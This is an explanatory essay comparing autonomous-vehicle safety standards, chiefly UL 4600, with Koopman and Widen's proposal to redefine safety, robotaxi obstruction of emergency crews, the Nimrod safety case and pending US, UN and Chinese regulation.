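In slides for a US partnership on mine automation, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) call UL 4600's lists of prompt elements "seeded hazard lists". A team that starts without a list will mostly think of hazards its own members have met, and a seeded list adds hazards that other people have met. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Tech that a standard for drug infusion pumps had already helped manufacturers in this way.

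UL 4600 requires a developer to consider every prompt element, but the developer can decide that an element doesn't apply. The maker of a delivery robot that carries no passengers can deal quickly with an element about passengers, but has to notice it first. An element's grade can also matter. For example, adding up the risks from separate hazards is only "highly recommended".

#### The perception clause

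The clause on perception shows why this approach doesn't need a definition of malfunction. The clause requires at least two measurements, the rates of false negatives and false positives. Suppose a car misses four of the 10,000 pedestrians it meets in a set of tests. Its false negative rate is 1 in 2,500. If it also reports three pedestrians who aren't there for every 1,000 hours of driving, that is its false positive rate.

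The developer could set the software to report a pedestrian on weaker evidence. The car might then miss only one person in 10,000, but it might also react to 30 imaginary ones every 1,000 hours. Each time it brakes for nothing, the car behind could run into it. The false negative rate alone would show the improvement but not this added risk, which is why the false positive rate is needed too.

Using the rates also avoids the argument over whether missing a pedestrian in low sun is a malfunction or a performance insufficiency, because the miss counts as a false negative either way.

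But a rate alone can still mislead, because it treats a pedestrian whom the car misses at 200 metres but sees at 150 the same as one it never sees. A careful developer would count the two cases separately. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* concluded that testing perception in a way that reflects safety was still an open problem, so the clause calls for evidence that the industry didn't yet know how to produce well.

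#### The hazard log

The hazard log that UL 4600 requires is a running record of the hazards a developer has identified and what it has done about them. An entry for unexpected snow might look like this:

- Hazard: snow that nobody forecast covers the lane markings and makes the road slippery.
- Source: the car's surroundings, with no fault in the car.
- Response: the car slows down gently, stops in its lane, switches on its warning lights and contacts the remote help desk.
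- Remaining risk: another vehicle runs into the stopped car.
- Evidence: local weather records, trials of the stop on snow, and data on collisions with stationary vehicles.

An entry for a failed brake controller would have the same form, so a reviewer can compare the two and see that the response to the snow depends on working brakes.

### Leaving a condition out of the ODD

UL says a vehicle need not deliver full service in every situation on the list, and it expects many developers to put difficult conditions outside the ODD. A developer who excludes a condition has to argue that the exclusion doesn't itself result in unacceptable risk.

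Koopman (2025) argues that a safety case is incomplete unless it addresses who or what will handle a departure from the operational design domain (ODD), the environment specified for the product. Without this requirement, a developer could exclude snow, children and cyclists from the ODD, then present a sound safety case that doesn't address what happens when the vehicle encounters them.

One of UL's examples is a car that can't use unpaved roads without lane markings. The developer argues that its maps and geofencing, a virtual boundary the car won't cross, will keep the car off all such roads. That deals with farm tracks, but a city street can also lose its markings for a few days and stay open to traffic while a crew resurfaces it. So the developer also has to argue that it will identify such streets quickly.

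#### Snow, with numbers

UL gives a similar example about snow. The developer excludes snow from the ODD and doesn't send cars out when snow is forecast. Snow remains in the safety case because it might fall during a trip that began in good weather. The developer argues that the car can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. The developer also argues, with evidence, that snow is so rare in that location that the extra risk from occasional stops is acceptable.

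UL gives no figures. With invented ones, the calculation might go like this:

1. Snow that nobody forecast catches 1 mission in 50,000, where a mission is a single trip.
2. Every car that it catches stops in its lane.
3. One such stop in 2,000 causes an injury, usually because another vehicle hits the stopped car.
4. The risk is 1/50,000 × 1/2,000, or one injury in 100 million missions.

The developer can check the first figure against weather records. The figure of 1 in 2,000 is much harder to support. At these rates, the fleet would have to complete about 100 million missions to make 2,000 stops in snow, and even then the developer would expect only one injury. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as closed-track trials or records of what happens when ordinary cars break down in snow. A reviewer should ask whether those situations are similar enough to the fleet's stops in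 snow.

The figures also depend on where the car operates. If the company expands to a city where 1 mission in 500 runs into unexpected snow, the same car with the same software would injure someone once in a million missions, which is 100 times as often. The exclusion was acceptable because of the old city's weather, so the company would need a new argument before opening in the new one.

Multiplying averages can also hide a problem, because snow affects many cars at once. Suppose a fleet completes 10,000 missions a day, or 3.65 million a year. At a rate of 1 in 50,000, about 73 missions a year would be caught in snow, and they could all be on the same afternoon. Seventy-three cars stopped in traffic lanes across one city are more dangerous than 73 stops spread over a year. Drivers would have to swerve around several of them on the same icy street, and ambulances would have fewer ways through.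 A developer who measured the danger of isolated stops would underestimate the risk.

### Adding up the risks

In the original city, the developer might check hazards one at a time, comparing snow's risk of one injury in 100 million missions with a limit for each hazard. If the limit is one in 10 million, also an invented figure, snow passes with a tenth of the permitted risk, and the developer would move on to the next hazard.

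Suppose the log contains 300 hazards, each with the same risk as snow. Each one passes the developer's own rule, but together they cause 300 injuries in every 100 million missions, or three in a million. If the safety case allows the whole item at most one injury in a million missions, the car causes three times as many injuries as allowed. A fleet that completes 10 million missions a year would cause 30 injuries a year instead of the permitted 10.

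A stricter limit for each hazard would solve the problem only if the developer knew how many hazards there would be. With 300 hazards, the limit would have to be 1 in 300 million to guarantee the total, and with 600 it would have to be 1 in 600 million.

A team can also meet a limit on individual hazards by splitting one hazard into several, without making the car any safer. Suppose the risk of injuring a pedestrian at night is 1 in 5 million missions, which is over the limit. The team replaces that entry with four, for wet streets, dry streets, junctions and car parks, each with a risk of 1 in 20 million. All four are now under the limit. Splitting the entry would not help the team meet a limit on total risk, because the four risks still add up to 1 in 5 million.

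UL 4600's advice on summing risks is therefore one of the more important differences between the two views. A company that treats malfunctions separately could hire someone to add their risk to the risk from all other hazards. It would then be doing much of what UL 4600 recommends, with its documents arranged differently.

The total also has weaknesses. It leaves out any hazard that nobody has thought of, so a careless team can get a lower figure than a thorough one. The developer also has to decide how much to count events of different severity, such as a scratched door and a death. Simple addition misses cases where one hazard makes another worse, such as glare when the brakes are weak, so the developer has to look for these combinations and enter them separately. Even so, a rough total gives a reviewer information that 300 separate passes do not.

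### Four events under four standards

The differences between the standards are easiest to see in particular events. Suppose a driverless car has trouble on four different days. On the first, its brake controller fails. On the second, low sun blinds its camera. On the third, it meets snow that nobody forecast. On the fourth, it can't determine what to do next, so it stops in its lane and blocks a fire engine. Only the brake controller has malfunctioned. The camera reached a design limit, the designers left snow out of the ODD, and they intended the car to stop when it couldn't determine what to do.

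The cautious stop is the hardest of these to classify. Under ISO 21448, the lack of a rule about emergency vehicles might count as an insufficiency of specification, but Koopman and Widen note that the standard is generally based on the assumption that losses will come from crashes. UL 4600 covers the fire scene, and its snow example already includes the risk of stopping in a lane. However, a delay to a fire engine is a loss under UL 4600 only if it has bad consequences, which can be hard to establish.

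IEC 61508 is a general standard, and carmakers normally use ISO 26262 instead, so the entries for IEC 61508 apply its definitions to cases it wasn't written for.

| Event | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brake controller fails | Covered, as a foreseeable fault | Covered, and the main kind of case it deals with | Left to ISO 26262 | Covered as a defect; the developer can use its ISO 26262 work as evidence |
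| Low sun blinds a working camera | The hazard analysis should include it if it is reasonably foreseeable | Not covered, because the camera works as intended | Covered, as a performance insufficiency that glare triggers | Covered, as misleading sensor data and under the perception clause |
| Snow falls that nobody forecast | The hazard analysis should include it if it is reasonably foreseeable | Not covered, because nothing has malfunctioned | Covered if the harm results from a functional insufficiency, such as a missing specification for snow | Covered even though snow is outside the ODD; the developer must argue that excluding it is safe |
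| A cautious stop blocks a fire engine | The hazard analysis should consider whether a safety function creates a new hazard | Not covered, because the designers intended the stop | Unclear; possibly an insufficiency of specification if the delay leads to an injury | Covered if the delay leads to a loss, which may be hard to show |

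## The view that UL 4600's idea of safety is still too narrow

When an autonomous vehicle stops out of caution and holds up a fire engine, UL 4600 covers the stop only if the delay leads to a loss. Koopman and Widen think this points to a weakness in how the standard defines safety. Koopman was himself the standard's lead technical contributor.

Koopman and Widen argue that ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 all treat safety as lowering the risk from hazards that developers have identified. UL 4600 does so more thoroughly, but a developer still shows that a product is safe by showing that the remaining risk is low enough. Koopman and Widen would have the developer show that the product stays within a set of limits, of which a limit on total risk is only one.

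### Four jobs that drivers used to do

Koopman and Widen start from four jobs that designers have traditionally left to the driver:

- Coping with an open world, where a car will meet objects and events that nobody listed before its release.
- Enforcing the car's own limits, which includes noticing that it has gone beyond them.
- Fitting into a social system that no designer controls, made up of other drivers, police officers, road crews and everyone else who uses the street.
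- Respecting legal and ethical limits, even where breaking them might lower the total risk.

UL 4600 already covers part of this list through its requirements on monitoring after release and on departures from the ODD. The car still has to recognise that it has left its ODD, which is difficult for software that learned from examples. It might classify the yellow tape around an emergency scene as a harmless strip of plastic, because nothing in its training connected the tape with an instruction to keep out. Robotaxis have dragged such tape and fallen power lines down a street.

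The social system is harder to fit into a list of hazards. In November 2026, police cars on a California freeway were weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, a maneuver called a rolling roadblock. A robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came up behind them and tried to pass. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, doubts that the result would have been too bad, since Waymo's cars are good at not hitting things. But he describes the danger of a car driving down a road that police or construction workers believe is closed. He sees driving as social behaviour as well as a matter of rules, and most drivers would guess that they should stay behind the police.

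### Stopping in front of a fire engine

San Francisco's emergency responders had reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work by August 2023, and the fire department's count later reached 74. According to Koopman and Widen, nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had harmed a person. An obstruction might go like this:

1. A robotaxi turns into a street where firefighters are laying hoses, and its software can't find a path that it rates as safe.
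2. The car stops in its lane, as its designers intended. Its chance of hitting anyone falls almost to zero.
3. A second fire engine arrives and can't get past.
4. A firefighter leaves the fire to deal with the car.
5. The second crew reaches the building two minutes late.

Whether the car did the right thing depends on which of these steps the developer analyses. Suppose driving on slowly through such a scene would kill someone once in 10,000 times, and a stopped car never hits anyone. A developer who counts only collisions will choose to stop. But if one stop in 50 delays a crew, and one delay in 100 leads to a death, stopping kills someone once in 5,000 times, twice as often as driving on. A developer who also counted the delays would look for a third option, such as turning off before the car reaches the fire.

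All these figures are invented, and the 1 in 100 would be especially hard to replace with a real one, because a patient who dies after a delay might have died anyway. The San Francisco reports don't rule out that rate. If each of the 74 incidents had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a death, the chance that none of them did would be 0.99^74, or about 48%. But a count of incidents doesn't show how long the delays lasted or how often ordinary drivers get in the way.

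UL 4600 defines a loss as a "substantive adverse outcome". A developer could conclude from this that 74 obstructions without a proven injury include no losses. Koopman and Widen would count the obstruction itself as a loss, because it puts people at risk and takes firefighters away from the emergency.

### What regulators have done

Regulators increasingly treat obstruction as a safety problem in its own right. Texas began requiring licenses and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

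On 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and told developers to concentrate on fixing the problem. The letter did not name any company or set a performance target.

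NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told TTNews (2026) that emergency crews don't bring extra people to drive robotaxis away. He planned to meet developers within weeks, but NHTSA does not appear to have published any results from those meetings.

The letter supports Koopman and Widen's broader view of safety, since NHTSA called such vehicles a danger to the public without citing a particular injury. But it also suggests that regulators can make do with existing terms. NHTSA called the inability to detect emergency scenes and respond appropriately a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. The term fits a car that fails to notice a fire better than one that notices it and stops exactly as specified.

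California went further in October with a rule that penalises companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The penalty does not depend on proof that anyone was harmed. But 30 minutes is a long time in an emergency, and the two-minute delay in the example would not trigger it.

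On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave the cause as "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the construction zone, or both. Its software update gave higher priority to staying out of construction zones. This is close to what Koopman and Widen describe, because a car can reduce one risk by driving somewhere it should not be.

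*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo finished installing the update in June, but its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless called the company's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

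Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. California decided that this overall record did not excuse a dangerous pattern of driving at speed among construction workers. But it didn't need a new definition of safety to decide this, because such driving is a hazard in the ordinary sense.

### When a lower total is not enough

Tesla programmed its driving automation to roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, until a safety recall ended the practice. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that rolling stops improve safety overall by reducing rear-end collisions. Suppose they prevent 50 injuries a year from those collisions but cause 10 injuries to people crossing the road. Total injuries would fall by 40 a year, so a developer who judged safety by total risk would keep the feature.

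Koopman and Widen think the public would still find the risk unreasonable, because the company would have programmed its cars to break traffic law. If a car rolled through a stop sign and hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, the company could also be liable for negligent driving. In the real case, though, NHTSA said the feature could increase the risk of a crash, so the recall doesn't show what a regulator would do if breaking the law prevented injuries.

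Passing a stopped school bus raises a similar issue, because drivers must legally wait whether or not a child is crossing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query in November into whether Waymo's software update had failed to prevent its cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

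#### Fewer deaths, but more pedestrians killed

Koopman and Widen's other hypothetical is a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians killed | 150 | 300 |
| Other people killed | 850 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

A limit on total deaths favours the new technology. A developer could try to protect pedestrians by giving their deaths more weight, but the "after" column would come out worse only if that weight exceeded 4.33, and any particular number would be hard to defend. Requiring that pedestrian deaths not rise rules out the "after" outcome without a weight.

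If the constraint keeps the cars off the road, 500 more people die each year. Koopman acknowledges in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that some supporters of the technology see a moral imperative to deploy it to save lives. People who put fairness first can answer that pedestrians would be harmed for a benefit that goes mostly to people in cars. The constraint is easier to defend during design, when engineers may still be able to protect both groups, than as a reason to withdraw a fleet that is already saving lives.

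Koopman and Widen had already argued in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that an acceptably safe vehicle must meet several criteria at once. It should pose less risk than human driving in comparable conditions, avoid negligent driving, and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups.

Evidence of such a shift can be hard to interpret. Of the 74 incidents in San Francisco, 11 (15%) happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district that is also one of the busiest places in the US for emergency crews. If the district accounts for 15% of the city's emergency calls, robotaxis are no more likely to obstruct a call there than elsewhere. Its residents would still bear more of the obstruction, and a city might reasonably ask companies to test somewhere else first.

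### The proposed definitions

Koopman and Widen propose new definitions for UL 4600 that refer to stakeholders, who include the people a loss might affect as well as the company and its customers.

| Term | UL 4600 | Proposal | What would change in a safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | A substantive adverse outcome, from damage to property or the environment to human death | An adverse outcome, including damage to the system itself and negative effects on society | Holding up a fire engine could count even if nobody can connect the delay to an injury |
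| Risk | The probability of a loss event combined with its severity | The probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders | The developer would examine who bears the losses and whether many happen together |
| Safety constraint | No entry in Koopman and Widen's summary | A limit that stakeholder requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system | The developer would identify limits, such as making a full stop at stop signs, and argue that the car meets each one |
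| Acceptable | Sufficient to achieve the overall item risk set in the safety case | Meets all safety constraints, as shown by the safety case | One unmet constraint would defeat the claim, however low the total risk |

The change to "acceptable" matters most. In the pedestrian example, a developer could set a limit of 600 deaths in a UL 4600 safety case and pass with 500. Under the proposal, the developer would also set a limit for pedestrians, and the car would fail.

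Koopman and Widen would also remove "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. The developer would then have to argue that the car is acceptably safe wherever it ends up, including outside its ODD.

### Is a new definition necessary?

A careful developer could do most of this without changing UL 4600. The standard already counts losses other than injuries to people, and whoever writes the safety case defines acceptable risk, so they can add a limit on pedestrian deaths or a rule about fire engines.

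Koopman and Widen accept that engineers could interpret the existing terms more broadly, but they doubt that companies would. A company that mainly wants to comply has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation, and training people to read the terms more broadly won't remove that incentive. Koopman and Widen also think a standard should be explicit enough not to need unofficial guidance.

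That is a good reason to make the requirements explicit, but the same company could also interpret the new definitions in whatever way demands the least of it. It could consult few stakeholders, or decide that a blocked street matters little to the ones it consults. The proposal would work much better if someone outside the company supplied at least some of the constraints, which raises the question of who should set acceptable risk.

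The UL 4600 committee could add prompt elements about blocked emergency vehicles and risks to particular groups without redefining safety, and developers would then have to consider both. The case for a new definition is strongest when the total risk is low but one group's risk is high. Prompt elements alone wouldn't settle whether that is acceptable, because "acceptable" would still refer to the overall risk.

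Engineers seem to have published little direct criticism of the proposal, which Koopman and Widen describe as the start of a discussion. Koopman has continued the argument in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), where he compares the car industry's usual definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, to the absence of poison. A car that isn't dangerous enough to recall may still not be acceptably safe, just as food that isn't poisonous may still not be fit to eat.

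### Can engineers use so broad a definition?

Some of the losses that concern Koopman and Widen have little to do with a car's design. If robotaxis attract passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars, deaths could rise even if each robotaxi is as safe as a human driver. A safety team can't fix that by changing the software. If the safety case had to cover it, the team would need to forecast fares and bus timetables, and would have less time for brakes and cameras.

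Koopman and Widen recognise the problem. They say that analysing every hazard in the wider transport system is usually beyond a developer's scope and resources, and they suggest turning harmful effects on other people into rules for the car. In their examples, a car should pull out of the travel lanes when a fire engine is nearby with its lights or siren on, even if its software detects no risk of a collision, and should avoid a road where an earlier robotaxi has got stuck. Engineers can build and test both rules without working out how many lives each would save. The loss of bus passengers doesn't translate into such a rule, so a city or a regulator is better placed to address it.

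Rules can also conflict. A car might have to break traffic law to let a fire engine through, by crossing a solid line or edging past a red light. The developer then has to decide which rule comes first, as Waymo did when it changed the priority of construction zones. That decision will often depend on which choice is more likely to hurt someone, so engineers would still need to estimate risk even if safety were defined as satisfying constraints.

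## The view that UL 4600 leaves too much to the developer

Under UL 4600, the developer writes the safety case, decides in it how much risk is acceptable, and can have someone from its own company assess the result. A critic could approve of everything in the standard about hazards such as snow, fire scenes and cows, and still object that a long list of hazards protects nobody if the company that wants to sell the car also decides whether it has dealt with them well enough.

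### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

UL excludes acceptable risk from the standard's scope twice. Under legal and policy issues, it excludes the level of risk that society would accept. Under ethical issues, it excludes resolving questions of acceptable risk, as well as comparing the severity of different losses.

Suppose two companies operate identical cars that injure someone once in 2 million missions. One company's safety case allows one injury in a million missions, so its cars pass, while the other's allows one in 5 million, so its cars fail. Both companies can follow UL 4600, and the one with the looser limit gets to put its cars on the road.

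The developer's freedom to weigh losses against each other can matter just as much. Suppose a software update would prevent 30 serious injuries a year but cause one extra death. UL 4600 doesn't settle how many serious injuries a death should count for. A company that counts a death as 10 serious injuries would install the update, and one that counts it as 100 would not.

*Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), a survey published a few months after UL 4600's first edition, described the lack of such criteria as the standard's limitation.

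### Who checks the safety case

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in September 2021, explains that the assessor does not have to come from outside the company. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence. Experts within the development team do the substantive technical assessment.

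Suppose a safety case claims that the car fails to detect one pedestrian in 10,000, and cites a test report. An auditor can confirm that the report exists and contains that figure. Whether the tests included enough people in dark clothing at night is a technical question, and the people who designed the tests may be the ones who answer it.

Outsiders may never learn what level of risk a developer has accepted. The developer doesn't have to show technical information from the safety case to the public or any other organisation. The assessment report describes how fully the developer has met the standard's requirements, but leaves out the contents of the safety case. A city could learn that a robotaxi company conforms to UL 4600 without learning how many injuries the company considers acceptable.

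### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to safety cases more generally. Her main worry is confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and discount the rest.

A developer can produce a misleading safety case without being dishonest. Suppose a team runs 20 braking trials on a wet road, and the car stops too late in two of them. The engineers investigate, find that a tyre was worn, and leave those two trials out. They never check the tyres in the other 18, because those results didn't seem to need explaining. In the safety case, they report 18 successes in 18 trials and believe the result is accurate.

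The bias can also spread to whoever reviews the argument. According to Andrew Rae's summary in a 2014 mailing-list discussion, Leveson was concerned that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries. Leveson argued in the same discussion that a required process avoids this problem, because the company doesn't choose what to show the regulator or leave out negative evidence. If a rule required the team to report every braking trial, the regulator would see all 20.

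Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked why the same bias doesn't cripple civil aviation. The US aviation regulator authorises engineers called designated engineering representatives to approve technical data on its behalf, and some of them work for the manufacturer whose designs they review. This is good evidence that an employee can be a competent assessor. But the regulator gives these engineers their authority and can take it away, while an assessor inside a company that follows UL 4600 voluntarily has no authority from a regulator.

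*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message to the list, adds that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment in both aviation certification and safety-case proceedings. Its author had seen no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases, and thought prescriptive rules could also introduce bias. The example was an IEC 61508 rule that lets a developer reuse old software as "proven in use" under requirements the author considered weak. A developer could satisfy that rule with paperwork and still know little about how the software would behave in a new product.

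Habli, Alexander and Hawkins partly agree with each side. They reject some criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as that companies always wait until the end of development to write safety cases. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Most of the evidence in this dispute is engineers' experience, which doesn't show how often the bias changes a result.

### The Nimrod safety case

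On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which Haddon-Cave (2009) called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review*, the report of an inquiry commissioned by the British government. He found that the safety case had missed the key dangers.

BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, drew up the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team handled the third. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

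The aircraft had serious design flaws that had lain dormant for years. One involved a hot-air duct and another a modification for in-flight refuelling. The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a safety case prepared with proper skill, care and attention would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

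The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the result as an exercise in documentation rather than analysis. If a team already believes that an aircraft is safe, a missing analysis can look like a gap in the paperwork instead of a reason to inspect the duct. A robotaxi company whose cars have driven millions of miles could make the same mistake about an event they haven't encountered.

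Critics and supporters of safety cases can both cite the Nimrod accident. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the review as finding that safety cases were a major contributor to the accident and had created a "culture of paper safety". Yet Haddon-Cave also called the Nimrod safety case the best opportunity to find the flaws, which suggests that he objected to how badly it was prepared.

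Requiring an external assessor under UL 4600 would not be enough on its own. The Nimrod team had an independent adviser from another company, and the safety case still missed the fire risk. An outsider helps only if they examine the engineering, have time to do it properly, and can refuse to approve the result.

### What supporters of UL 4600 can answer

UL 4600's lists of prompt elements address part of Leveson's concern. Even an auditor who checks only for completeness can see whether the developer has responded to an awkward hazard on the list. An entry about fuel reaching hot surfaces might have made the Nimrod team look at the duct, but it would not have stopped them from writing that the risk was low.

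Supporters can also point out that fixed tests go out of date, and that developers can design a car to pass a test they know in advance. Developers can update a safety case whenever the car or the city changes. But the lists in the standard also need updating. In his FAQ, Koopman expected a new version every year or two, but the latest edition dates from March 2023.

The lack of a pass mark is easier to defend. UL treats the level of risk society accepts as a matter of law and policy, and a committee that includes carmakers and insurers has no obvious right to decide it for everyone. A regulator could set a limit, such as one injury in a million missions, and use UL 4600 for the rest, so that the two companies with identical cars would get the same answer.

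Someone independent still has to judge the developer's simulations, because a regulator's limit does little good if the developer can choose a flattering estimate to compare with it. Suppose the limit is one injury per million missions, the cars injure someone once in 500,000, and the developer's simulations put the figure at one in 2 million. The safety case would show the cars comfortably inside the limit when they actually cause twice as many injuries as it allows.

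### Which companies use UL 4600

A company can use UL 4600 without conforming to it, by borrowing its structure or a few useful entries from its lists and ignoring the rest. To conform, it has to meet the standard's requirements, consider the prompt elements and have an independent assessor examine the safety case.

Gatik, which makes driverless deliveries for companies including Walmart and Kroger, calls UL 4600 the "ideal foundation" for its safety case framework, according to UL Standards & Engagement. That is more than a passing reference, but Gatik could base its framework on UL 4600 without meeting every requirement. The source is also the standard's publisher, which promotes UL 4600 to truck companies as a competitive advantage.

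Waymo has said less. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes UL 4600 as a "suggested standard" and discusses it alongside other guidance, including a summary of methods from a group of carmakers and suppliers. The paper shows that Waymo knew of the standard in 2020, but not that the company conformed to it.

Neither of these companies, nor the self-driving truck company Aurora, appears to have published a full UL 4600 assessment report. They may have good commercial reasons for that, and the standard doesn't require publication. But without the reports, outsiders can't use the industry's experience to judge how strict the assessments are.

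### What regulators require

Regulators could make some of these decisions instead of developers. By late 2026, several had chosen a benchmark or begun work on one, but not all of them had chosen to use a safety case.

| Rule | Stage in late 2026 | Does it require a safety case? | Who judges? | Does it go beyond malfunctions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | Agreed by July 2026 | Unconfirmed | A government authority, in countries that approve vehicles before sale | Yes, the system must be able to do the whole driving task |
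| SELF DRIVE Act, a US bill on automated vehicles | Not passed | Yes, before sale | The manufacturer, though the regulator could ask to see it | Yes, including emergency vehicles and school buses |
| BUILD America 250 Act, a US bill that covers automated trucks | Passed in committee, with no vote by the full House | Yes | The manufacturer, under a standard that the Department of Transportation would write | Yes, it compares the truck's safety with a human-driven truck's |
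| Tests planned by NHTSA | In preparation | Not in the plan its administrator described in July | The manufacturer would certify that the vehicle meets the tests | Yes, the tests would cover driving behaviour |
| China's standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles | Approved, and in force from 1 July 2027 | Unconfirmed | The government, which already approves Level 3 cars | Yes, it compares the system with an attentive human driver |

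#### The two bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would ban the sale of an automated vehicle unless its manufacturer had developed a safety case. The bill uses the format of claims, arguments and evidence, but the argument has to support "the conclusion of the manufacturer" that the vehicle doesn't present an unreasonable risk. It also has to include the acceptance criteria that the manufacturer used. The manufacturer would therefore still decide what counts as safe enough, as it does under UL 4600.

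The bill would require the manufacturer to explain how the vehicle recognises the limits of its ODD, responds to pedestrians and emergency crews, and complies with traffic law. These requirements cover much more than broken parts, so a car that stopped in front of a fire engine could fall short of them even if it was working exactly as its designers intended.

The regulator could request the safety case, but the manufacturer wouldn't have to wait for approval before selling the vehicle. Smart Cities Dive reported that an earlier draft would let manufacturers certify their own safety cases. In written testimony for a January House hearing on that draft, Brooks (2026) objected that it allowed commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

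*Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, explains that under the bill, states could not ban the sale of a vehicle whose manufacturer had developed a safety case. A weak safety case could then do more harm than none, since it would remove a state's power to keep the vehicle off the market.

Congress Docket's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists a subcommittee session on 10 February as the last action on the bill. The BUILD America 250 Act got further. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the House transportation committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. The act would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for automated trucks.

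Under the BUILD Act, the manufacturer would have to argue that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. That is a firmer benchmark than "unreasonable risk", although Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* notes that this safety case, too, would support the manufacturer's own conclusion. The safety case would have to include the ODD, the engineering methods and a cybersecurity plan.

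The full House has not debated or voted on the bill and is unlikely to do so before the new Congress, Davis (2026) reported on 6 November in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. But Rick Larsen, who is expected to chair the transportation committee from January, wants to start negotiations from the bill, so the safety case requirement could return.

#### NHTSA's move towards tests

NHTSA has considered approaches closer to UL 4600. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (Federal Register, 2020) listed the standard among possible ways to reduce risk during development, alongside functional safety and the safety of the intended functionality. NHTSA (2024) then proposed a programme in which companies' applications would include independent assessments of their safety processes, which would have directly addressed the complaint about self-assessment.

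In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Morrison, described a different plan. The agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and devise tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison wanted a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". The agency planned to ask for comments first and to finish before the end of President Trump's term.

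Tests prevent the developer from setting its own pass mark, but they only cover what the regulator decides to test. If a car stops for a school bus on a test track, that is clear evidence about how it handles school buses, but very little evidence about how it would handle a rolling roadblock. Even for school buses, a car that fails to stop 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent trials in a row, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. A regulator could require both tests and a safety case, using the safety case for hazards that are hard to stage.

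#### The UN and China

Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* reported on 7 July 2026 that UN members had agreed on approval rules requiring an automated car to be at least as safe as a human driver. The German trade magazine called the demands on the cars' driving skills modest. In January, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) had invited American comments on a draft. PolicyRisk's *UN Seeks Comments on Worldwide Safety Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reported that the draft included a general requirement that the system can perform the whole driving task.

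Under the same UN rules, who makes the decision could depend on the country. Some countries require a government authority to approve vehicles before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually steps in afterwards if it finds a problem.

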